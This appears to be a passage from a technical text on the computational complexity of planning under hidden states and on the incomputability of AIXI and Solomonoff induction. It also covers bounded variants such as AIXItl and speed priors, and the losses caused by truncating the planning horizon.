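The reduction from quantified formulas does not show that finding a nearly optimal plan is hard. A false formula might leave only one clause unsatisfied, and only after one particular sequence of coin flips. With 50 flips and 400 clauses, the agent would then lose about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ in expected reward, which any approximate planner could ignore.

Lusena and colleagues close this gap with a result from Adi Shamir's work on interactive proofs. The result turns any problem in PSPACE into a game against chance in which the best player wins either almost always or almost never. The environment now has to check the whole formula instead of one clause, so the agent must repeat the variables' values as the environment goes through the clauses. An agent could cheat by changing its answers. To prevent this, the environment stores the value of one randomly chosen variable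 without revealing which, and an agent that later contradicts that value receives no further reward. Over enough repetitions of the game, the agent does not gain by cheating.

From this they prove that a polynomial-time program can approximate the best expected reward of every POMDP with non-negative rewards only if P = PSPACE. This holds however loose the guarantee is, so a program whose error never exceeded 99% of the true value would have to solve the same hard problems as one whose error never exceeded 1%.

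Simpler policies are easier to write down but can still be hard to find. Finding the best policy that reacts only to the latest percept is NP-hard, and Lusena and colleagues show that even finding one at least as good as the average policy of this kind is NP-hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers any policy with a short description and places the problem of finding the best one in a class between NP and PSPACE.

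Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no program can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP with discounted rewards, whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. A program can still approximate the best value as closely as desired, because sufficiently distant rewards add very little to the total.

### From one environment to a mixture

The theorems about POMDPs assume that the agent knows the model, but they also apply to an agent with several candidate environments. If each candidate is a POMDP with $|S|$ hidden states, the agent can treat which candidate is true as part of the hidden state. A mixture of $M$ candidates is then one POMDP with $M|S|$ hidden states, so planning with it is still in PSPACE when the agent has a full list of the candidates.

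The hardness carries over too. In the reduction above, the hidden clause never changes, so each clause can be a separate candidate environment with prior weight $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses. An agent that knew which candidate was true would only have to satisfy one clause. All the candidates give the coins the same probabilities, so the weights do not change until the final reward arrives. Planning is still PSPACE-hard, even though the agent has nothing to infer before then.

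Planning is hard for history-based agents such as AIXI even when they know the environment, provided the environment can use the whole history. Such an environment can give a reward of 1 at the end if the actions and coin flips together satisfy the entire formula. The best expected reward is then 1 exactly when the quantified formula is true. A short program can describe this environment, although a table with one row for each history would be exponentially large. Leike and Hutter cite a related result that planning in POMDPs remains PSPACE-complete when actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

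By contrast, planning in a Markov decision process stops being tractable when the agent does not know which of several such processes it is in. Bovy and colleagues report that planning for a finite set of candidates is PSPACE-complete even if the agent can see the state. Their agent has no prior and judges a policy by how it does in the worst candidate. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2014) shows that certain other guarantees, which are undecidable for POMDPs in general, become decidable when only the environment is unknown.

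Planning is easier when the candidate environments are deterministic. Under a fixed policy, each candidate and starting state then produces only one history. With a million candidates that each have one starting state, and a horizon of 100, a policy needs at most 100 million entries, however many histories are conceivable. A program can check such a policy quickly, which puts the problem in NP. Finding the policy is still NP-hard, and if there are too many candidates, the policy has too many entries to handle.

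### Which results are certain

| Problem | Encoding | Complexity | Is a polynomial-time method impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inference in a Bayesian network | tables | exact: #P-hard; approximate: NP-hard | yes, if P ≠ NP |
| planning with a visible state | tables, horizon in unary | P-complete | no, backward induction is one |
| planning with a visible state | tables, horizon in binary | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
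| approximate planning with a visible state | features | EXP-hard | yes |
| planning with hidden states, exact or approximate | tables, horizon in unary | PSPACE-hard | yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| reaching a given discounted reward with hidden states, infinite horizon | tables | incomputable | yes, and so is any slower method |

The conclusion about POMDPs rests on a safer assumption (P ≠ PSPACE) than the one about inference (P ≠ NP). NP lies inside PSPACE, so if P and NP differ, P and PSPACE must differ too, but nobody has proved either inequality.

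One lower bound holds whether or not P equals PSPACE, because it assumes that the planner can run the environment but cannot read its code. Suppose the environment gives a reward for only one secret sequence of $h$ actions. Each run tests one sequence, and a failed run rules out only that sequence. With two actions to choose from at each step, any planner that is certain to find the right sequence needs $2^h - 1$ runs in the worst case.

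Hardness theorems also concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast methods may find good policies for many POMDPs, although none can guarantee this for all of them. The theorems also don't apply to a single problem of fixed size. The toy agent has four combinations of button and mode, and only its horizon can grow. It could round each posterior to a grid with steps of 0.01, which has 176,851 points, and plan by backward induction over those points. A horizon of 30 would then take about 21 million branches instead of the $10^{18}$ leaves of the expectimax tree, with some rounding error. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* gives the general running time of this approach as $(\mathrm{poly}(h)/\varepsilon)^{|S|}$, where $h$ is the horizon, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward and $|S|$ is the number of hidden states. This is polynomial in the horizon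 but exponential in the number of hidden states.

### When percepts are informative

The hard POMDPs above give the agent almost no information about the hidden clause. In that paper, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi ask what happens if every percept must be somewhat informative. Let $b$ and $b'$ be two probability distributions over the hidden states, and let $Ob$ and $Ob'$ be the distributions of the next percept that they imply. A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if, for every such pair,

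$$\lVert Ob - Ob' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\,\lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. If the toy agent knows its button, $\gamma$ is 0.6, the difference between the chances of a coin in the two modes. The condition places no restriction on how the hidden state changes.

Under this condition, old percepts soon stop mattering, and an algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time

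$$h\,(|X||A|)^{C\log(|S|h/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. For fixed $\gamma$ this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$. At $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, compared with $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. The improvement shows only at long horizons. Even if $C$ were 1, the bound for the toy agent with a known button and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would exceed the size of the expectimax tree until the horizon reached 58 cycles.

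Probably no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* proves a nearly matching lower bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, which states that 3SAT with $n$ variables requires time exponential in $n$.

Observability fails for the toy agent if it does not know whether the button is live. The button's type is then part of the hidden state, and two distributions that differ only in that type predict the same next percept, so $\gamma = 0$. Observability always fails when there are more hidden states than percepts.

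Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace that condition with a weaker one. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the hidden state from the latest percept alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever that state is. The toy agent can guess "good" after a coin and "bad" after nothing, and guess the type of button at random with equal probability. Its guess is right with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the condition holds with $\rho = 0.4$.

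The agent never finds out which guesses were right, but the probability that ten in a row are all wrong is only about 0.6%. If it knew when it last guessed correctly, it could compute its current posterior using only the history from that moment on. Dobson and colleagues have the planner store, for each recent cycle, the probability that the last correct guess happened then, rounded to a grid. For fixed $\rho$, this again gives approximate planning in quasi-polynomial time. The new condition is also easier to check, because computing the best $\rho$ takes polynomial time, while computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

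Bovy and colleagues show that exact planning is PSPACE-hard even when the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2 in every cycle. Their proof depends on the case where the agent never sees the state, which has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ over 100 cycles. An approximate planner can ignore that case, and it needs only quasi-polynomial time because such a POMDP is 1/2-decodable. Exact planning also becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if the other percepts reveal nothing. The agent then needs to remember only the last state it saw, when it saw it, and what it has done since.

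For a large mixture, however, decodability gives little help. The success probabilities of a guessing rule, added up over all hidden states, cannot exceed the number of percepts, so

$$\rho \le \frac{|X|}{|S|}$$

A million candidate machines with two modes each have two million hidden states in total. With two percepts, $\rho$ is then at most one in a million. The exponent in the running time is proportional to $1/\rho$, which makes it too large for the guarantee to be useful at any practical horizon.

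## All computable environments: from intractable to incomputable

An agent with a finite class of computable environments and a finite horizon can always finish its calculations if it has enough time. AIXI cannot, because its class contains every program that could serve as an environment, and some of these programs produce percepts for a while and then run forever without producing another. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, and AIXI faces the same obstacle. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can pick out the programs that stop producing percepts, so the mixture has to include them.

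### Approaching the mixture from below

The difficulty is easiest to see in Solomonoff's mixture, which predicts but does not act. It gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits.

A computer can run all programs in parallel by taking turns. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, and so on. Whenever a program finishes printing $x$, the computer adds $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total, as Leike and Hutter (2015) describe in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. But a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print $x$ after a trillion, so we can never tell how far the total is below $M(x)$. A quantity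 that a program can approach from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

Predictions are harder to approximate. The chance that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, a ratio of two rising totals, so its estimate can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far that print $x$ and then a 1 have a total weight of 0.008, and those that print $x$ and then a 0 have a total weight of 0.002. The estimated chance of a 1 is 0.8. If slower programs with a total weight of 0.006 then print $x$ and a 0, the estimate drops to 0.5, and later discoveries could raise it again. The estimates converge, so the prediction is limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes limit computability from the more useful case in which a program can reach any precision chosen in advance.

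No method can compute the mixture's predictions. If one could, another program could use it to print, at every step, a bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 1/2. The mixture would then give the first $n$ bits of this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. But the program that prints the sequence is itself part of the mixture, so its weight is always included in the sum. If the program is 100 bits long, the probability can never fall below $2^{-100}$, which contradicts the upper bound by bit 101.

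### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some incomputable problems are further out of reach than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by the form of the question:

- "Does this program ever halt?" asks whether *there is* a step at which it halts. Running the program can confirm a yes but never a no. Such questions form the level $\Sigma_1$.
- "Does this program run forever?" makes a claim about *every* step. Running the program can confirm a no but never a yes. Such questions form $\Pi_1$.
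- "Does this program print infinitely many symbols?" asks whether, *for every* number $n$, *there is* a step by which the program has printed $n$ symbols. Running it can confirm neither answer. This question belongs to $\Pi_2$.

Each further alternation of "there is" and "for every" adds a level. Quantified Boolean formulas alternate in the same way, but their variables have only two values, so a program can try every combination. Here the variables range over all whole numbers, so a program would never finish trying them all.

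A question belongs to $\Delta_n$ if it can be written in both $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$ form. $\Delta_1$ contains the computable questions, and $\Delta_2$ contains the limit computable ones, for which a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. For questions above $\Delta_2$, no program can do this without a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. A number has the same place in the hierarchy as the question of whether it is greater than a given fraction.

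Leike and Hutter show that the mixture becomes harder to compute if it leaves out the programs that eventually stop printing, which cannot describe a world that goes on forever. To decide whether a program counts, one must then know whether it prints infinitely many symbols. Their proof uses a specially designed universal machine, the computer on which all the programs run, with a special program for each number $n$. The program prints a marker and then continues forever only if a certain statement about $n$ is true, where the statements are too hard for any series of guesses to settle. One could tell from the marker's probability in the reduced mixture whether the statement is true, so that mixture cannot be limit computable on this machine. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 is a milder remedy that leaves them limit computable.

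### Ties between actions

AIXI must also compare actions. With a finite horizon, the value of each action is limit computable, but that is not enough to find the best one. If the true values of pressing and waiting are equal, the estimates for both converge to the same number, and which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. A program can never tell an exact tie from a tiny difference that it has not yet resolved.

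The toy agent starts with a tie of this kind, because the chance of a coin in the first cycle is 0.5 whether it presses or waits. It can compute both values exactly, find that they are equal and choose either action. For AIXI, detecting a tie takes one more level of the hierarchy than computing the values. Leike and Hutter place the optimal policy in $\Delta_3$ and conclude that AIXI is not limit computable by default, but their lower bounds are not all this strong. They prove that in some environments of the class, an optimal policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties is not limit computable. For AIXI itself with a finite horizon, they prove only that, on some universal machines, its choices are at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly states only that exact AIXI "may be" as hard as $\Delta_3$.

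The problem disappears if the agent accepts a small loss $\varepsilon$. A program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, it stops switching, even if the actions are tied. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding each value to a grid, which makes an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI limit computable. The permitted loss can also shrink towards zero over time, so little reward is lost.

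But even if an agent is limit computable, there may be no program that computes its actions and halts. To see why exact AIXI is incomputable, suppose a program computed its policy. We could then build an environment that runs this program and gives no reward as long as the agent's actions match the program's output. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. This environment is computable, so it belongs to AIXI's class and has some positive weight $w$. As AIXI follows its policy and receives no reward, the reward it expects from continuing falls towards zero. The expected value of deviating is always at least $w$, on a scale where 1 is the best possible value, so AIXI must eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

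Approximation does not always help either. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines, an agent within 1/9 of the best value would solve the halting problem. The mixture gives a large weight to an environment that offers a choice between a certain reward of 1/2 per cycle and a reward of 1 per cycle that begins only if a particular program halts. To choose well, the agent has to know whether the program halts. On such a machine, no formula can predict how long the series of guesses takes to settle, because a program could then wait that long and give the right answer.

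### An infinite horizon

Many descriptions of AIXI include a fixed lifetime, which gives the impression that the agent would be undefined without one. Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that he restricted the lifetime mainly because the total reward might have no limit as the lifetime grows, not to make the agent computable.

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the environment gives a reward only once, when the agent first presses a button, and the reward in cycle $t$ is $1 - 1/t$. There is no best policy, because waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing.

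Discounting solves this. If the agent multiplies the reward in cycle $t$ by $0.9^t$, pressing is worth 0.486 in cycle 3, 0.492 in cycle 4 and 0.472 in cycle 5, so pressing in cycle 4 is best. In general, an optimal policy exists for every environment in AIXI's class if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discount factors have a finite sum.

The definition of value must also allow for environments that stop producing percepts. The older, iterative definition sums the rewards of every history of $m$ cycles, weighted by the history's probability, and takes the limit as $m$ grows. This leaves out any history that ends before cycle $m$, along with its rewards, so the agent in effect assumes that it will survive forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward, after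 which the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that uses the iterative definition chooses the tiny reward.

The recursive definition avoids this by adding the reward for the current cycle to the discounted value of whatever follows. If nothing follows, the agent keeps what it has earned. The definition also improves computability. Because rewards are non-negative, the sum never falls as the cut-off moves further ahead, so a program can approximate the value from below.

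| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| knows a computable environment that never ends | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI, finite horizon | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ (limit computable) |
| AIXI, infinite discounted horizon, recursive value | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ (limit computable) |
| AIXI, infinite discounted horizon, iterative value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

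The table gives the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter prove. With the recursive definition, AIXI is on the same level whether its horizon is infinite or finite. An agent that knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal policy even with an infinite horizon, since distant rewards add very little. AIXI's incomputability therefore comes from its class of environments.

A finite horizon makes AIXI computable in one trivial sense. For any single lifetime, the optimal policy is a finite table, so some program contains it, but no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

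### AIXI*tl*

Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Here $t$ is not the cycle number. The programs are policies rather than environments. In each cycle, a program receives the history and returns an action and an estimate of the reward it would earn from then on, averaged over AIXI's mixture.

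Hutter describes the algorithm as follows, with a third limit, $l_P$, on the length of proofs:

1. List every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that are valid proofs, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. If a program does not finish in time, set its estimate to zero.
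4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.
5. Add the new percept to the history and return to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program that always returned an enormous estimate would win every time. AIXI*tl* cannot check an estimate against the true value, because that value is incomputable. But the value can be approximated from below, so a program can run the approximation for a fixed number of steps and return the result, which is never too high. With more steps, such programs come as close as desired to the best possible value. Hutter proves that in every cycle AIXI*tl* acts on an estimate at least as high as that of any program within the three limits.

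The search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, but the agent does it only once. After that, each cycle takes on the order of

$$2^l \cdot t$$

steps. Programs continue from where they stopped in the previous cycle, so this time does not increase as the history grows.

With $l = 100$ there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs. If each may take a million steps per cycle, a computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second would need 40 billion years for one cycle, about three times the age of the universe. That is an upper limit, because the agent runs only programs for which it found a proof, but the search for proofs goes through every string up to length $l_P$. A proof has to include the program it is about, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. If $l_P$ is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the search takes roughly $10^{307}$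 steps. A limit of $l = 100$ bits is also far too low to include many interesting programs. Raising $l$ to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, gives $10^{2408}$ programs.

Hutter acknowledges other weaknesses in AIXI*tl*. It ignores a program that acts well if no short proof shows that the program's estimates are safe. It may also switch programs from one cycle to the next, which is a problem if a program cannot continue a strategy that another one began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

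Code-breaking illustrates the difference between AIXI and AIXI*tl*. In RSA, the public key determines the secret one, but every known method for ordinary computers takes far too long to find it when the keys are large. AIXI needs very little experience to learn to read the messages, because a short program can describe the search and AIXI's definition counts bits of information but not computing time. AIXI*tl* would have to find the key within its time limits, and Hutter concludes that no practical amount of preparation would be enough.

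Hutter expected AIXI*tl* to behave more and more like AIXI as all three limits grow. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this can be proved when the value can be approached from below, though the result depends on the strength of the proof system. If rewards may be negative and the agent treats missing probability as a chance that the world ends, the value generally cannot be approached from below. More computing time may then reveal further losses, so an estimate from a partial calculation can be too high.

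### A bounded mixture that keeps the search tree

Before he describes AIXI*tl*, Hutter considers a more obvious way to bound AIXI. The agent keeps the mixture but includes only environments with programs of at most $l$ bits that run in at most $t$ steps, and then plans by expectimax. With $|A|$ actions, $|X|$ percepts and a horizon of $h$, the time per cycle is on the order of

$$(|A|\,|X|)^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

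This agent must do the computation for every environment in the class at every leaf of the search tree. For the toy machine with a horizon of ten, the tree multiplies the work by about a million.

The guarantee is also weak. In chess, the bounded mixture would match any program that searches the game tree by brute force in time $t$, but such programs play badly for realistic $t$. The running time of AIXI*tl* has no factor for the tree because each candidate program does its own planning, using any method that fits into $t$ steps. AIXI*tl* therefore competes with good chess programs as well as brute-force ones, provided they come with the necessary proofs.

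### Speed priors

Another way to make the mixture computable is to give slow programs less weight instead of excluding them. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. It rests on the postulate, stated in *The New AI*, that all the sequences no method can compute within time $t$ have a total probability of at most a constant divided by $t$.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compared Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, with a variant of their own, $S_{Kt}$. If a program $p$ takes $\tau$ steps to print the sequence, its weights are, up to a constant factor for $S_{\text{Fast}}$,

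$$S_{\text{Fast}}:\ \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{\tau} \qquad\qquad S_{Kt}:\ \frac{2^{-|p|}}{\tau}$$

Suppose a 100-bit program prints a sequence in $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, and a 120-bit program prints the same sequence in $2^{10}$. Solomonoff's mixture gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight as the faster one. $S_{Kt}$ gives the faster program 1,024 times as much weight as the shorter one. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ favours the shorter program by a factor of 1,024, because it penalises each bit of length twice.

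Filan and colleagues compute either prior by running programs in phases. Phase $i$ gives each program of up to $i$ bits $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so the work roughly doubles with each phase. With $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the phases after $k$ together contribute at most $2^{-k}$ to a sequence's probability. A sequence of $n$ bits may have a probability as low as about $2^{-2n}$, so about $2n$ phases are enough. For $n = 20$, that takes about 86 trillion steps. With $S_{Kt}$, the bound on what later phases can contribute shrinks only in proportion to $1/k$, so the method may need about $2^n$ phases. For $n = 20$, that is about a million phases, and the number of steps has hundreds of thousands of digits.

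| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| time for any sequence | at most exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| time if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence | polynomial | at most exponential |
| errors on such a sequence | grow logarithmically | grow logarithmically |
| guarantee for random sequences | unknown | yes, if the probabilities are easy to estimate |

The times in the table are upper bounds. Filan and colleagues also prove, without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time program can closely approximate either prior on all sequences. The proof again uses a sequence constructed to make the predictor fail. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would a program that always printed the bit to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor would be wrong every time, but a close approximation of either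 prior should make few errors on any sequence that a polynomial-time program can print.

The same reasoning applies to Solomonoff's mixture. A predictor that learns every sequence in one of these classes cannot belong to the class. Fixing the allowed running time in advance avoids this limit. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Vovk, who constructed a polynomial-time predictor for all sources within a chosen polynomial time limit and a limit on program size. The predictor has no guarantee for a source that needs a larger polynomial. A speed prior also replaces only the learning part of AIXI, so an agent that used one would still have to search over possible futures or find some other way to plan.

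### What an incomputable ideal is for

Hutter defends AIXI as a definition of the problem that artificial intelligence has to solve. In his view, AIXI reduces this problem to computational questions, which is progress even if those questions are hard. He also expects AIXI to be a source of simpler models, as Solomonoff's theory was for the minimum description length principle, a practical method that chooses the model giving the shortest description of the data.

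Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence. They assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. If they are right, AIXI's environment class contains every environment that could physically exist. Real machines also face limits that don't apply to AIXI, such as the energy needed to erase a bit and the amount of information that fits into a finite region of space.

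For Leike and Hutter, an ideal agent must at least be limit computable. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls such agents "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice". This condition favours the recursive definition of value over the iterative one. But it does not guarantee practical use, because it sets no limit on how long the approximation may take. Hutter describes the convergence as too slow to have direct practical value.

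AIXI's incomputability also causes a problem within the theory. Its predictions are guaranteed to converge in computable environments, but an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the mixture belongs to its own class of hypotheses but the AIXI agent does not, so several such agents may never learn to predict each other. A variant called reflective AIXI avoids this by using an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that a limit computable version of this oracle exists, and considers reflective AIXI a better starting point for approximation than AIXI, though reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation.

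Leike raises a more basic doubt about whether a close approximation of AIXI would be a good agent. Changing the universal machine used to measure program length causes Solomonoff's mixture to make at most a fixed number of additional errors on a computable sequence, but it can change AIXI's behaviour completely. Leike constructs priors under which AIXI follows almost any chosen policy, as long as that policy keeps earning some reward, because it expects terrible consequences if it tries anything else. In a task where the agent must predict bits, such a prior can make AIXI get only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. He concludes that AIXI is an ideal only relative to a choice of prior.

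Extra exploration removes this dependence in the long run. Leike and Hutter describe a limit computable agent that explores more than AIXI and whose average performance approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. But to be sure it misses nothing, such an agent has to try even actions that could trap it permanently.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue that perfect rationality, where an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, is the wrong goal because no real machine can achieve it outside trivial environments. Finding the right action is not much help if it takes too long. Their example is a chess program that always chooses the best move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long. An agent could instead work out which calculations are worth doing, but that also takes time and is often harder than the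 original decision.

They propose to look for the best program rather than the best action. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same task environment. Such an agent always exists, because a given machine can run only finitely many programs. To show that one can sometimes be constructed, they work out optimal programs for a simple model of an automated mail-sorting facility. They suspect, but do not prove, that simple designs that guarantee the right choice only eventually are poor starting points for finding such programs.

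AIXI*tl* does not meet this standard. It competes with programs that take $t$ steps per cycle but may itself take $2^l$ times as long, and a machine fast enough to run it could run much better programs. Hutter would have preferred an agent that takes only $t$ steps and matches every other program under that limit, but he doubts that one exists. Russell and Subramanian can guarantee a best program because they fix the task environment, which requires knowing a good deal about it. AIXI is meant for cases where the designer knows almost nothing about the environment.

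*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats limited capacity as part of the agent's situation rather than as a property of its hardware. It models the agent as a small part of an environment that can carry out any computation, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Because the environment simulates the agent, it is always larger than the agent, however much capacity the agent gains. AIXI has no such limit, but it cannot be computed.

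In this setting, Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent by its "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and argue that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. Interactivity does not include reward, so a designer cannot use it to identify the program that would get the most reward. But a reward-seeking agent inside such a world has the same capacity limit, so it cannot hold an exact model of everything around it.

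## What a fixed horizon saves and what it costs

An agent that knows its lifetime could plan all the way to its last cycle. If the toy agent did this over 1,000 cycles, its first search tree would have $4^{1000}$ leaves, or about $10^{602}$. If it looked only ten cycles ahead, each tree would have about a million leaves, and all the trees over its lifetime would have about a billion in total. With a fixed horizon $h$, the amount of planning per cycle does not depend on how long the agent lives, provided that predictions do not take longer as the history grows. Context trees meet this condition.

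The work is still exponential in $h$, so the horizon has to be short, and the agent ignores every reward that comes after it.

### The truncation bound

Discounting limits how much those later rewards can matter. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent multiplies a reward $j$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^j$. The largest possible value is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the agent would get from a reward of 1 in every cycle forever. The rewards beyond the horizon can add at most

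$$\gamma^h + \gamma^{h+1} + \gamma^{h+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $V$ be the value of a policy over the infinite future and $V_h$ its value over the next $h$ cycles only. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy by the first measure and $\pi_h$ the best by the second, then

$$V(\pi^*) \;\le\; V_h(\pi^*) + \frac{\gamma^h}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V_h(\pi_h) + \frac{\gamma^h}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V(\pi_h) + \frac{\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}$$

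The middle step holds because no policy does better than $\pi_h$ over $h$ cycles, and the last step holds because later rewards cannot be negative. An agent that plans only $h$ cycles ahead therefore loses at most a fraction $\gamma^h$ of the largest possible value.

The guarantee still holds if the agent makes a new plan in every cycle. It could always finish the old plan and add one more cycle at the end, which cannot lower the total. The new plan is at least as good as that, so the agent can expect at least the value it computed for its first plan.

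To keep the loss below a share $\varepsilon$, the agent needs a horizon of at least $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$ cycles. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 459 cycles.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Horizon for a loss of at most 1% | Leaves in the toy agent's tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 16,384 |
| 0.9 | 44 | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 0.95 | 90 | $1.5 \times 10^{54}$ |
| 0.99 | 459 | $2 \times 10^{276}$ |
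| 0.999 | 4,603 | $2 \times 10^{2771}$ |

A computer that evaluates a billion leaves per second can search 15 cycles ahead in about a second, 23 in a day and 27 in a year. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows losses of 86%, 79% and 76% of the largest possible value at those horizons. A horizon of 15 would guarantee a loss below 1% only if $\gamma$ were at most about 0.735. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the bound therefore guarantees very little at any horizon the computer can search.

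The actual loss may be anywhere below the bound. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AI$\mu$ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment in which an agent with a short horizon does badly. One action gives a reward of 4 immediately and sends the agent back to the start. The other gives nothing until the agent has chosen it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 cycles, an agent that always works towards the large reward collects 33,000, while one that always takes the small reward collects 792. In the paper's program, the agent must search at least seven cycles ahead to find the large reward, so an agent that searched only six ahead would miss nearly all of the available reward.

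At the other extreme, truncation can do no harm. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, uses the term "forecast horizon" for a planning horizon long enough to give the right first decisions for the infinite problem, whatever prices follow. Truncation is similarly harmless for the toy agent if it knows that its button is live. Pressing and waiting then always lead to opposite beliefs about the mode. If one action makes the good mode 74% likely, the other makes it 26% likely. These beliefs are equally useful for later cycles, because the agent can reverse the mode with a press. Only the next coin matters to the choice, so a horizon of one is as good as any other.

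The truncation bound depends only on $\gamma$ and the range of the rewards, so it cannot distinguish these cases. For planning with an accurate model, *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies several quantities that can. Some depend only on the rewards, some only on the transitions, and some on how the two interact.

### Information that pays off too late

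Information is worth nothing to an expectimax agent if the choices it would improve fall outside the horizon.

Suppose an agent with a horizon of $h$ cycles can use a machine that pays half a coin per cycle, or try a second machine. There is a 0.1 probability that the second machine pays a whole coin every cycle. Otherwise it never pays. Trying it once costs the agent 0.4 coins on average. If it pays, the agent gains an extra half coin in each of the remaining $h-1$ cycles, so the expected benefit is $0.05(h-1)$ coins. This exceeds 0.4 only if the horizon is at least ten cycles.

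An agent with a horizon of eight therefore never tries the second machine. Since it learns nothing about that machine, it faces the same choice in every cycle and makes the same decision. If it runs for 1,000 cycles, it gives up about 50 coins on average by not making one test.

The tiger problem has a similar threshold when the agent can also do nothing, because listening twice before opening a door requires a horizon of three. With a horizon of two, the agent can listen only once before it opens a door. Opening the safer door then yields $-6.5$ on average, so the agent always does nothing.

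In theory, MC-AIXI, the agent that Veness and colleagues built from context trees and a sampled search, could avoid this by planning to the end of its life. They found that infeasible even with sampling, so they used the longest horizon they could compute, from two cycles in a simplified poker game to 12 in a small grid world, and made the agent take random actions from time to time. In the tiger problem, where the horizon was five, the probability of a random action started at 0.99 and shrank by 0.01% per cycle, which gives about 9,900 random actions in total. The schedule for Pacman, where the horizon was four, gives about 100,000.

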